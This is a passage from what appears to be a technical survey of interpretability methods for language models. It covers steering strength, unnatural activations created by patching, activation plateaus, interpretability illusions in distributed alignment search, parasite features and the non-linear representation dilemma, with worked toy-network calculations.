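| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Raising the strength from 50 to 100 barely increases the added direction in the next block's input, but it halves everything else there. Past a certain strength, amplifying one feature mainly weakens all the others, so a change in the output may come from the missing information rather than from the feature.

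Normalisation also limits how strongly later blocks can respond, because their input always has the same length. As the added vector gets stronger, their contributions become negligible beside it, and the prediction at that position depends less and less on the prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the limit that a transformer's next-token probabilities approach. This damping also occurs at useful strengths. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that steering vectors in Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well at layer 24 than at layer 25, and that inserting the layer 24 vector just after layer 25's first normalisation step removed the difference.

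The effect depends on the size of the added vector relative to the stream, which a coefficient alone doesn't specify. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured this ratio for an unscaled steering vector in several sizes of the Qwen3 model and found that it varied between 0.12 and 0.27, with no clear relation to model size. Larger models still appeared easier to steer at a fixed coefficient, but this trend disappeared when the researchers corrected the units, the output measure, or the choice of layer and strength.

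The ratio of the intervention's size to the stream's length may not be sufficient either. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its coefficients by the length of the stream, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. Outputs became incoherent at layer 24, and the paper attributes this to the 2.5 times greater force. But if the stream was also 2.5 times as long, the ratio was the same at both layers. Layer 24's closeness to the output may matter more.

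### Natural values in unnatural combinations

A state can be unnatural even if each of its values occurs naturally, as the failed swap in the toy AND network showed. Grant and colleagues prove that, for nearly every shape the set of natural states might form, some swap of coordinates between two natural states produces a state outside that set.

Their simplest case is a disc of radius $r$. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$, measured from the centre, both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

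$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2},$$

or 41% beyond the edge. More generally, a swap that joins $u_1$ from one point with $v_2$ from another leaves the disc whenever $u_1^2 + v_2^2 > r^2$. The proof shows that some swaps do this, not that most do. For two points chosen uniformly at random, the probability works out at $\tfrac{1}{2} - 4/\pi^2$, or about 9.5% (a calculation that is not in the paper).

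Among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes always contains the result of such a swap. In a box, the range of each coordinate does not depend on the values of the others. This condition fails when some combination of individually possible values cannot occur. A change of coordinates can sometimes restore it. The rotation did so for the AND network because the network's two inputs occur in all four combinations.

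Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move a language model's activations. They tested mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 contexts, at four token positions and every layer. In the same model, they replaced 2,000 activations at layer 25 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. They also tested a version of DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 patched vectors. They compared natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance between paired points from two clouds, using the pairing that makes this average smallest. For all three methods, this distance exceeded a baseline that compared natural activations with each other.

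None of these interventions used a large steering factor, and even the autoencoder's reconstructions shifted the distribution of activations. But we can't tell from a distance measured over thousands of dimensions whether later layers respond to the part that shifted. Grant and colleagues say explicitly that the result doesn't invalidate any of the three methods.

### When leaving the natural distribution is harmless

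Some changes have no effect on what follows. The null-space of a weight matrix $W$ contains every vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$. Adding such a vector to an activation $h$ changes nothing, since $W(h+v) = Wh$. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any later computation $\psi$, which may be the whole remainder of the network. Its behavioural null-space, relative to a set $X$ of states, is

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \text{ for every } x \in X \,\}.$$

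Suppose a layer computes $y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal on natural inputs. Adding 2 to both leaves $y$ unchanged. This is harmless for a claim about $y$, but not for a claim about what $h_1$ contributes, because that contribution has risen by 2 and the $-h_2$ term has fallen by 2, which hides the rise.

Changing $h_2$ alone is more dangerous. If we start from the state (1, 1, 1, 1), where $y = 1$, and copy in $h_2 = 3$ from the state (3, 3, −1, −1), where $y = -1$, we get (1, 3, 1, 1) and $y = -1$, as if $h_2$ determined the decision. But on natural inputs, the decision depends only on $h_3$ and $h_4$. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models, although it could arise when the inputs to a layer vary in only a few dimensions.

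A departure from the natural range can also be harmless because later layers don't depend on an activation's exact value. Suppose they respond only to the sign of a variable $b$, which is near 5 when another variable $a$ is high and near 2 when $a$ is low. Copying $b = 2$ into a state with high $a$ creates a combination that never occurs naturally, yet the output stays the same. This doesn't undermine the claim that $b$ acts through its sign, but the patched state doesn't show how $a$ and $b$ normally vary together.

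Grant and colleagues argue that whether a departure from the natural range is harmful depends on the claim being tested, and they doubt that anyone could write a final list of all harmless departures. They call a departure pernicious if it undermines that claim, for example by activating a hidden pathway.

### A silent unit that gives the right answer

Their main example is a small network built by hand, which shows how a successful intervention can mislead. A state has four entries, and three ReLU units take them as input:

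$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The score is $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$, and a positive score means class A. Class A has two natural states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The unit outputs are (0.25, 0, 0) for the first and (0, 0.5, 0) for the second, so both scores are positive. Class B also has two natural states, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and every unit outputs zero for both. The third unit therefore outputs zero in all four natural states.

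A researcher now looks for the direction that separates the classes and takes the difference between their average states:

$$\delta = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) - (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5).$$

Adding $\delta$ to the first class B state (case 1) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), with unit outputs of (0, 0, 0.5). Adding it to the second (case 2) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), with outputs of (0.25, 0, 0). The network returns "A" both times, so the intervention has a perfect success rate. In case 1, the score comes entirely from the third unit, which the network never uses on natural inputs. In case 2, it comes from the first unit, which also identifies one of the natural A states.

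Grant and colleagues add $\delta$ only at its original strength, but the weights also let us work out what happens at other strengths. (The arithmetic from here to the end of the table is not theirs.) If we add $t\delta$ instead of $\delta$, the third unit outputs

$$u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5t - 1) \ \text{in case 1}, \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5t - 2) \ \text{in case 2}.$$

It opens at a strength of 2/3 in case 1 and at 4/3 in case 2.

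| Strength $t$ | Case 1: units 1 and 2 | Case 1: silent unit | Case 2: units 1 and 2 | Case 2: silent unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 |

At strength 3, the silent unit supplies 3.5 of the total 4.75 (about 74%) in case 1 and 2.5 of 4.25 (about 59%) in case 2. Increasing the strength has therefore activated the hidden pathway in case 2, where it was previously inactive. However, the answer does not necessarily depend on the silent unit, even when the unit's share is large. In case 1, deleting the unit stops the network from answering "A" at strength 1, but at strength 3 the other two units still supply 1.25, which is enough to keep the answer "A".

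Grant and colleagues test their reading of case 1 by moving the patched state to the nearest point between the two natural A states. The network then no longer returns "A", which they take as confirmation that the original effect came from the departure from the natural range. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the check would give the same result in case 2, where the silent unit did nothing. In both cases, the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of class A, and the network gives that average a score of 0.

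### Changes that stay dormant

An intervention can also look clean in the tested context and cause trouble in another. Grant and colleagues extend the network to three classes with the scores

$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + c - 1,$$

where $c$ is a number supplied by the context. The highest score wins, and A wins a tie with B. After the case 1 intervention at strength 1, only $u_3$ is active, at 0.5. This gives A and B 0.25 each and gives C a score of $c - 0.5$. The answer is "A" as long as $c$ is below 0.75, and "C" above that.

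In the natural states, $u_3$ is zero, so C cannot win unless $c$ exceeds 1.25. (The paper gives a looser bound of 1.) A researcher who tests only contexts with $c$ below 0.75 will see the expected answer every time. When $c$ is between 0.75 and 1.25, the same intervention gives an answer that no natural state would produce. Ruling out such dormant changes would require testing every context, which Grant and colleagues concede is infeasible.

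### Plateaus in real language models

We can't infer from the toy network how often this happens in trained models, but experiments that gradually move a language model's activations away from their natural values give some indirect evidence. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small and rotated them in random directions without changing their length. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Adding a random direction with strength 8.4 to a state of length 10 rotates it by the same angle. This flat region, called an activation plateau, did not appear when they started from random vectors instead of real activations.

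Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, shifted a model's activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. When the prompts were dissimilar, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" replacing "very", the output stayed close to the first prompt's, jumped partway along, and then stayed close to the second's. When they were similar, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost steadily. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and models with random weights hardly showed it. Results were similar for several other model families, but not for Gemma.

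In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus seem to come mainly from thresholds in the MLPs, even though attention and normalisation can both saturate. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, tested this by freezing the output of one type of block at its average over the whole path. Freezing the MLPs eliminated the plateaus, while freezing attention made little difference. A version of the model without its normalisation steps gave nearly the same curves. The plateaus built up gradually over the layers, and at the boundary between two plateaus many MLP units switched on or off within a short distance. But these paths kept the activation's length close to normal, and normalisation could still dominate when an intervention makes the vector much longer.

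These switches complicate the lesson of the toy network. Janiak and colleagues compared the two ends of such a path, both natural activations, and found that hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer had switched, though the path seemed to cross only one boundary between stable regions. Opening a previously silent unit therefore doesn't prove that an intervention has found a hidden pathway, because the model may use that unit on other prompts.

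The effect of moving an activation also depends on the direction. Heimersheim and Mendel reported that moving towards another real activation affected the output sooner than moving in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that comparison. The direction from activation $x$ to activation $y$ is $y - x$, so moving along it also removes $x$. When they used the difference between two unrelated activations instead, real and artificially generated activations gave nearly the same results. Heimersheim has since said he is less confident in the original finding. Multiplying a feature by 0 or 2 moves the activation equally far in opposite directions, but Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, cite earlier work by Jack Lindsey in which removing a feature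 had a much larger effect than doubling it.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) test this question with better controls on six models, including one from the Gemma family. They take two directions, such as wealth and gender, and measure the angle at which each one breaks the plateau, meaning the change in a late layer passes a set threshold. They repeat this for mixtures of the two and fit an exponent $p$ to the results. If the model is no more sensitive to the pure directions than to their mixtures, $p$ is 2. A higher value means a mixture must go further than either direction alone to break the plateau.

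In Gemma-2-9B, the median exponent was 2.30 for directions from contrasting prompts and 2.19 for a sparse autoencoder's most active features. Random directions and other controls stayed near 2. The effect is consistent but small. If a model is equally sensitive to two directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone (again, not the paper's arithmetic). The true features might show a stronger effect, since the tested directions only approximate them. In a toy model with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the directions rotated away from those features.

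One explanation for the plateaus is that models correct errors. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, each active feature slightly disturbs others, and later layers need to suppress the disturbance without suppressing real signals. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim regard their results as consistent with this, but they also consider that plateaus may reflect a more general robustness learned in training, or that later layers may pull any slightly unnatural state back towards natural ones.

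Whatever their cause, plateaus are another reason a weak intervention can fail. Removing one feature may leave the activation on the same plateau, even if the model uses that feature. The synonym swap in Haiku needed a strong injection, perhaps because the injection had to push the activation across a plateau's boundary. This is a conjecture, since the plateau experiments used other models.

Plateaus may also offer less protection after an intervention than before it. Giglemiani and colleagues built synthetic GPT-2 activations from a sparse autoencoder's features and did not find the plateaus around them that surround real activations. A vector made from recognised features can evidently still lack something that the model's later layers respond to.

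### What dose-response curves can reveal

A dose-response curve plots the effect of an intervention against its strength. It shows whether the effect exists at natural strength or only far beyond it. If the researcher measures more than the intended effect, it also shows where the model starts to break down. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) steered a model towards various personas with coefficients from 1 to 20. For most personas, the intended trait became stronger at first, peaked at a low to moderate coefficient and then faded. The coherence and relevance of the answers fell throughout, nearly to zero at the largest coefficients. Wu and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they measured steering strength relative to the length of the residual stream vector.

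A token's probability can peak as steering gets stronger even when nothing inside the model breaks, so the peak does not reliably mark the point where the intervention leaves the natural distribution. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show this in a simplified model where every logit changes in exact proportion to steering strength, with no thresholds. The probability of most tokens still rises, peaks and falls, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and a few tokens eventually take nearly all of the total. Suppose the logits at strength $\alpha$ are 5 for "the", $2\alpha$ for "Paris" and $3\alpha - 4$ for "Seine". The probability of "Paris" is under 1% at strength 0, 58% at strength 3 and 2% at strength 8. It falls because the logit for "Seine" grows faster and overtakes the logit for "Paris" at strength 4.

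A sudden change in slope is no better as a sign of trouble, because the curve alone doesn't show whether a bend comes from the silent unit or from a unit that the network uses naturally. In the two-class ReLU network, the case 1 score is flat up to a strength of 2/3 and then rises with a slope of 1.5, which increases to 2 at strength 1 and 2.25 at strength 2. The first bend occurs when the silent unit becomes active, and the other two come from units that the network uses naturally. In case 2, the bend at strength 1 comes from an ordinary unit and the one at 4/3 comes from the silent unit.

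A smooth curve of effect against intervention strength doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. The same unit crosses its threshold at different strengths on different prompts, so averaging over many prompts blurs the bends. And if a hidden pathway opens at a very low strength, the rest of its contribution can follow a straight line, just as a natural mechanism's would. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to compare the units that carry the effect with those that carry the behaviour on natural inputs.

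## How can an intervention succeed through a feature the model does not use?

In Grant and colleagues' toy network, the direction that activated the silent unit was the difference between two averages. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains the direction to produce the answers that the algorithm predicts, and its objective does not measure whether the network normally works this way. If a misleading direction produces those answers more reliably than a faithful one, DAS will select the misleading one.

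A high-dimensional space contains many directions that the model does not use. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units, and an output matrix maps their values to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. The matrix's null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes along them do not affect the MLP's output. Activations still vary along these dimensions, so they can reflect a property of the input that the MLP does not pass on.

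For a patch along some direction to work, the two prompts must differ along it, and moving along it must change the output. A search can find one direction with the first property and an unrelated direction with the second, then add them. With few prompts, the first direction need not represent any real property of the prompts, because a few hundred activations in 3,072 dimensions are usually linearly independent, so some direction separates them under any labelling.

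### The illusion in two dimensions

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, call the result an interpretability illusion. It needs only two coordinates. Suppose $h_1$ is −1 or +1 depending on the input, but no later part of the network reads it. The second coordinate, $h_2$, is 0 on every natural input, but the output equals $h_2$. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 changes the base activation to

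$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\, v .$$

Take the diagonal direction, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, and patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0):

$$h' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0, 1).$$

The output moves from 0 to 1. Patching the other way gives (0, −1), and the output moves to −1. A researcher who predicted that the property behind $h_1$ controls the output would see the output move as predicted both times, although the network never uses $h_1$. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ causally disconnected and $h_2$ dormant.

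Patching $h_1$ alone has no effect because the model does not use it, and patching $h_2$ alone has no effect because both inputs have the same $h_2$. Patching both coordinates also has no effect, since it produces the other natural state, (1, 0). The diagonal patch works only because it replaces the state's component along the diagonal and leaves the rest unchanged.

An optimiser would find the diagonal by itself, because intervening along a direction at angle $\theta$ to the first axis moves the output by $2\cos\theta\sin\theta = \sin 2\theta$, which is largest at 45 degrees. The maximum change is 1, half the distance between the two inputs.

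### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, using the store sentences. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, heads in layers 7 and 8 send the final heads a signal about which name to ignore. The signal mostly encodes whether that name came first or second, so a single direction could plausibly carry it. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find that direction at the last token, once inside the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between test prompts that differed only in the order of the names ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"). A successful patch makes the model assign a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one.

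| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Stream direction from DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the average preference switched to the wrong name. (For the stream, "null-space" means the directions that the final heads' query weights ignore, which is only a proxy, because other parts read the stream too.)

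The MLP rows match the two-dimensional example. Patching one direction cuts the model's preference for the right name almost in half, while patching the whole activation slightly strengthens that preference. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminates most of the effect. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect when the same part is removed. It still outperforms a patch of the whole stream, so training may have added a little to its effect too.

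In another control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction inside it, with an even stronger effect than the original. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so this success must come from the search.

They also found the illusion in factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts that the model knew, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they trained a direction to patch so that the model would give the other fact's answer. These patches often worked, whereas patching the entire MLP activation had a negligible effect. As before, removing the null-space part of each direction eliminated the patches' effect.

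This result also bears on model editing. Makelov and colleagues prove that, for any patch along one direction in an MLP, a rank-one edit to the MLP's output weights produces the same MLP output at that token. They offer this as an explanation for why earlier researchers could successfully edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

Makelov and colleagues argue informally that the illusion should be common. Suppose an early head writes a signal to the residual stream, a later head reads it, and an unused MLP sits between them. The MLP also reads the stream, so its hidden units will usually contain a trace of the signal. Its output matrix can write almost anything to the stream, so some hidden state would reproduce the signal that the later head reads. The illusion needs both of these conditions, and most circuits described so far skip over many MLPs that could meet them.

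They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, because every signal from earlier layers has to pass through it at that position, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP.

### Does using a null-space make an explanation false?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that Makelov and colleagues had found ordinary facts about distributed representations, and that a direction can overlap a null-space and still be the one the model uses. The reply responds to a 2023 preprint, and Atticus Geiger, who co-developed DAS, is an author of both the reply and the version of that preprint published in 2024.

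Their example, taken from the original paper, is a network that copies its input. It maps $x$ to three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. Patching $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching the diagonal direction between $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5. Makelov and colleagues treat the $h_3$ patch as faithful and the diagonal patch as an illusion.

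Wu and colleagues then apply the null-space test to $h_3$. Its direction splits into a part that the output ignores and a part that it reads:

$$(0,0,1) = \underbrace{(0,-0.4,\,0.8)}_{\text{ignored}} + \underbrace{(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)}_{\text{read}} .$$

Patching with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because it uses the second part at its shortened length. If we rescale that part to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the faithful direction passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their case, but in this network it does the opposite. However, the diagonal also passes after rescaling, and without rescaling it gives 2.6 and looks *more* faithful than $h_3$. (These checks are not in either paper.)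 With a single output, the part that affects the output always points the same way, so the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones here.

Earlier layers make activations vary in many directions, and some of this variation can fall in the null-space of the next layer. Even a direction that the model uses will therefore normally lie partly in that null-space. It matters more how much of the intervention's effect remains when this part is removed, and in GPT-2 small the amount differed greatly between the MLP direction and the residual stream direction.

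Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, and they read this as a failure to find anything. They also warn that the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. Lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference but hardly changes the model's behaviour. That is true, but GPT-2 small doesn't start near 0.5. Its average logit difference was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1, and a 46.7% fall would leave odds of about 6 to 1. The patch had a real effect, though usually one too small to change the answer.

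They repeated the search and got almost the same scores, about 70% in the stream and 4% in the MLP. They conclude that this MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Makelov and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently, finding that the MLP's activations do reflect name position, but mainly in the part that cannot influence the output. A researcher who measured logits might have credited the MLP with nearly half the effect, even though counting flipped answers would have led them to dismiss it.

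Wu and colleagues object to the factual recall experiment on different grounds, because there the intervention did flip the answers. They point out that a direction trained on one pair of facts only has to implement the algorithm "return the source's answer", and they expect such directions to fail on other facts. They argue that DAS should be trained on many examples and tested on others. This is sensible advice, and Makelov and colleagues agree that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. But their name-position directions were trained on hundreds of prompts and scored on separate ones, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

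### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a broader problem that doesn't depend on a null-space. Their opening thought experiment starts with a language model that matches verbs to their subjects ("the key is", "the keys are") and adds one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't change the model's behavior. An alignment map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls verb number. Swapping the combined feature then makes the subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural.

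Trained models don't need the extra neuron because they already contain directions that separate inputs by gender, which *Parasite Features* calls discriminative directions. A steering direction is one along which moving far enough produces one of two outputs, depending on which way you move. A parasite feature joins a discriminative direction to a steering direction when the two are causally independent in the model.

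The model may use both directions without linking them. It might need gender to choose between "he" and "she", and number to choose between "is" and "are". This distinguishes parasite features from the original illusion, which Sutter and colleagues treat as a special case. In the original illusion, the direction that separates inputs has no effect on the output, and the direction that drives the output is inactive on natural inputs.

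Parasites are also harder to detect by looking for unnatural activations, because the steering direction may be active on other inputs. The model can therefore reach the patched state naturally, just not from the prompt in question. The paper classes parasites as a form of what Grant and colleagues call pernicious divergence, but comparing the patched state with the model's overall natural distribution may show little that is unusual.

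### Why amplification matters

A swap of one coordinate under any invertible linear map has the form

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, w ,$$

where $r$ is the direction the swap reads from and $w$ is the direction it writes to. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same vector of length 1. A general linear map only requires that $r \cdot w = 1$, so $w$ can be much longer than $r$ and point mostly elsewhere.

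In the two-dimensional example, let $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, \lambda)$. Patching from $(1, 0)$ into $(-1, 0)$ now gives $(1, 2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 5$ the output is 10, whereas no rotation could change it by more than 1. A small difference between two inputs can therefore cause a large shift along the steering direction.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create a parasite feature under three assumptions. First, the output must have a steering direction. Second, the input property must have a discriminative direction. Third, inputs with the same property must lie close together along the discriminative direction, relative to their distance from the point where the steering direction changes the output. Otherwise, any amplification strong enough to change the output when the property differs would also change it when the property is the same.

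The range of $\lambda$ that meets these requirements can be wide. Suppose the two classes lie at about −1 and +1 on the discriminative direction, with states from different classes at least 2 apart and states from the same class at most 0.1 apart. Suppose also that natural states lie between −1 and 1 on the steering direction, which determines the output beyond ±5. A swap between classes must work even when the state starts at −1 and has to pass 5, so $2\lambda$ must exceed 6. A swap within a class must be harmless even when the state starts at 1, so $0.1\lambda$ must stay below 4. Any $\lambda$ between 3 and 40 satisfies both conditions.

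A second theorem gives stricter conditions under which a parasite can arise even when the search is restricted to rotations. The main condition is that the classes must be so far apart that no amplification is needed. In the example, each class would have to lie more than 6 from zero instead of 1.

### Gender, verbs and addition

Two experiments show that such features exist in trained models, using maps slightly more expressive than a standard rotation. Both rotated the whole residual stream vector, applied an invertible linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, and then swapped one of those two.

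For the first task, Sutter and colleagues chose a deliberately nonsensical rule in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb ("The man next to the counter is") and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("The woman next to the counter are"). They trained an alignment for this rule in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. A competent English model should not contain such a rule, yet swapping the learned feature had strong effects in many layers on held-out sentences. Plain rotations also had some effect, but less consistently.

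The result varied between models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the more expressive map again did better than rotations in its best layer, scoring 2.83 against 2.03 on a log-odds scale. In GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation did at least as well, scoring 2.53 against the map's 2.46. A score of 2.5 means that the swap made the intended verb form about 12 times more likely relative to the other. The paper leaves open whether the rotations in GPT-2 Medium had found parasites, but the rule is absurd, so it is hard to see what else they could have found.

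Nobody would propose the gender rule as an explanation, so that parasite does no harm. The second task is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible. When a model adds 27 and 64, it might compute the two digit sums separately and store a "carry-one" variable. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes this hypothesis for Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. If the hypothesis is correct, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the more expressive map succeeded, and a researcher could easily have reported what it found as the missing feature.

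Sutter and colleagues moved the model's state to points across the two-dimensional plane that the map had identified and recorded the model's answers. The natural states with and without a carry formed two clusters along one diagonal, in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer changed by +10 or −10 only along the other diagonal. For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on real subject-verb number agreement. There, the singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

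They also removed the plane from the residual stream at that layer. Accuracy on additions fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. If the model relied on this plane to carry the one, removing it should have caused many errors. The drop is somewhat larger than expected from removing a random plane, so the model may make some use of this plane. They acknowledge that later parts of the model may have compensated for the removal.

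In the most convincing test, Sutter and colleagues trained the map to change the answer by a chosen number from 1 to 9 whenever the carry differed. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number, though carrying a one should not change a sum by 3 or 7. If the method finds a "carry-three" feature as readily as a "carry-one" feature, its success with carry-one is very weak evidence that Llama uses a carry variable. Llama could still have one that it encodes non-linearly.

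A third case shows that testing on new examples is not enough. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is" and trained a map to make food negative and entertainment positive, regardless of the adjectives. On nouns and adjectives absent from training, swapping between the categories made the intended sentiment about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The map generalised because the two directions it joined were general. All these interventions took place in the residual stream, so intervening there did not prevent the problem. It may stop a signal from bypassing the patch, as Makelov and colleagues argue, but the residual stream still contains many active directions that a map can join.

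### Any network, any algorithm

All the maps so far were linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) had already proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, an unrestricted invertible map can align any neural network with any algorithm for its task. The resulting interchange accuracy is 100%, so it provides no evidence for one algorithm over another.

The assumptions are fairly mild:

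- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, so no layer loses information about the input.
- Every output is reachable from some hidden state at each layer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. They concede that the third may fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

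Roughly, the theorem holds because a swap creates a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces. An unrestricted map can translate that combination back into any hidden state not already assigned to another combination, including one that makes the network give the predicted answer. In effect, the map can act as a lookup table with the right answer for each pair of inputs. The map then contains the algorithm, while the network only supplies a distinct hidden state to identify each input.

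They tested this with reversible neural networks as maps. The task, which Geiger and colleagues had used to introduce DAS, was to compare two pairs of objects. Linear maps worked much worse in the network's third layer than in the first two. Non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in all three, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network stores its variables. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy.

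The results on store sentences were more extreme. The proposed algorithm determines whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the answer. Sutter and colleagues tried to align it with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learn the task, but the maps aligned them with the algorithm anyway. With random weights, every model size reached 100%. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

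Sutter and colleagues give the main reply to their own theorem, which is that it proves only that a perfect map exists. They call this a form of extreme overfitting, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When they tried an algorithm that copies the first object in the comparison task before using it, even the non-linear maps stayed at about 50%, which they attribute to the maps being too small. So a practical search can fail even when a perfect map exists, but the search succeeded on the store sentences, and those results came from held-out data.

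Whether testing on new inputs helps depends on which inputs are chosen. A LessWrong post on a small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability describes a case where the tests cover only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The model's output depends on the first number, but an explanation based on the second can still count as correct under causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS. An input with two different numbers could expose the error, but more tests on the same two inputs would not.

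Another possible reply is to allow only linear maps, on the grounds that models encode features linearly. The theorem does not apply to linear maps, and they gave more plausible results in the Pythia experiments. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose roughly along with the model's ability to do the task and approached perfect only at the end of training. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start, before the model had learned anything.

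But evidence is growing that models encode some features non-linearly, and a linear search would miss those. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a restricted map may miss a real variable, while a powerful map may appear to find one that isn't there, and no principle determines how powerful the map should be. The parasite results add to the problem by showing that even a linear map can be too powerful. Researchers faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity in an earlier debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a property from activations. They proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, or penalising its complexity, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled the question.

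## Why do circuit explanations leave parts out?

Experiments can also miss parts that the model uses. Some omissions come from the tools. For example, an attribution graph can't show what its error nodes contain or why attention heads attend where they do. Other omissions come from testing one part at a time, and better tools alone would not prevent them.

### Two parts, four cases

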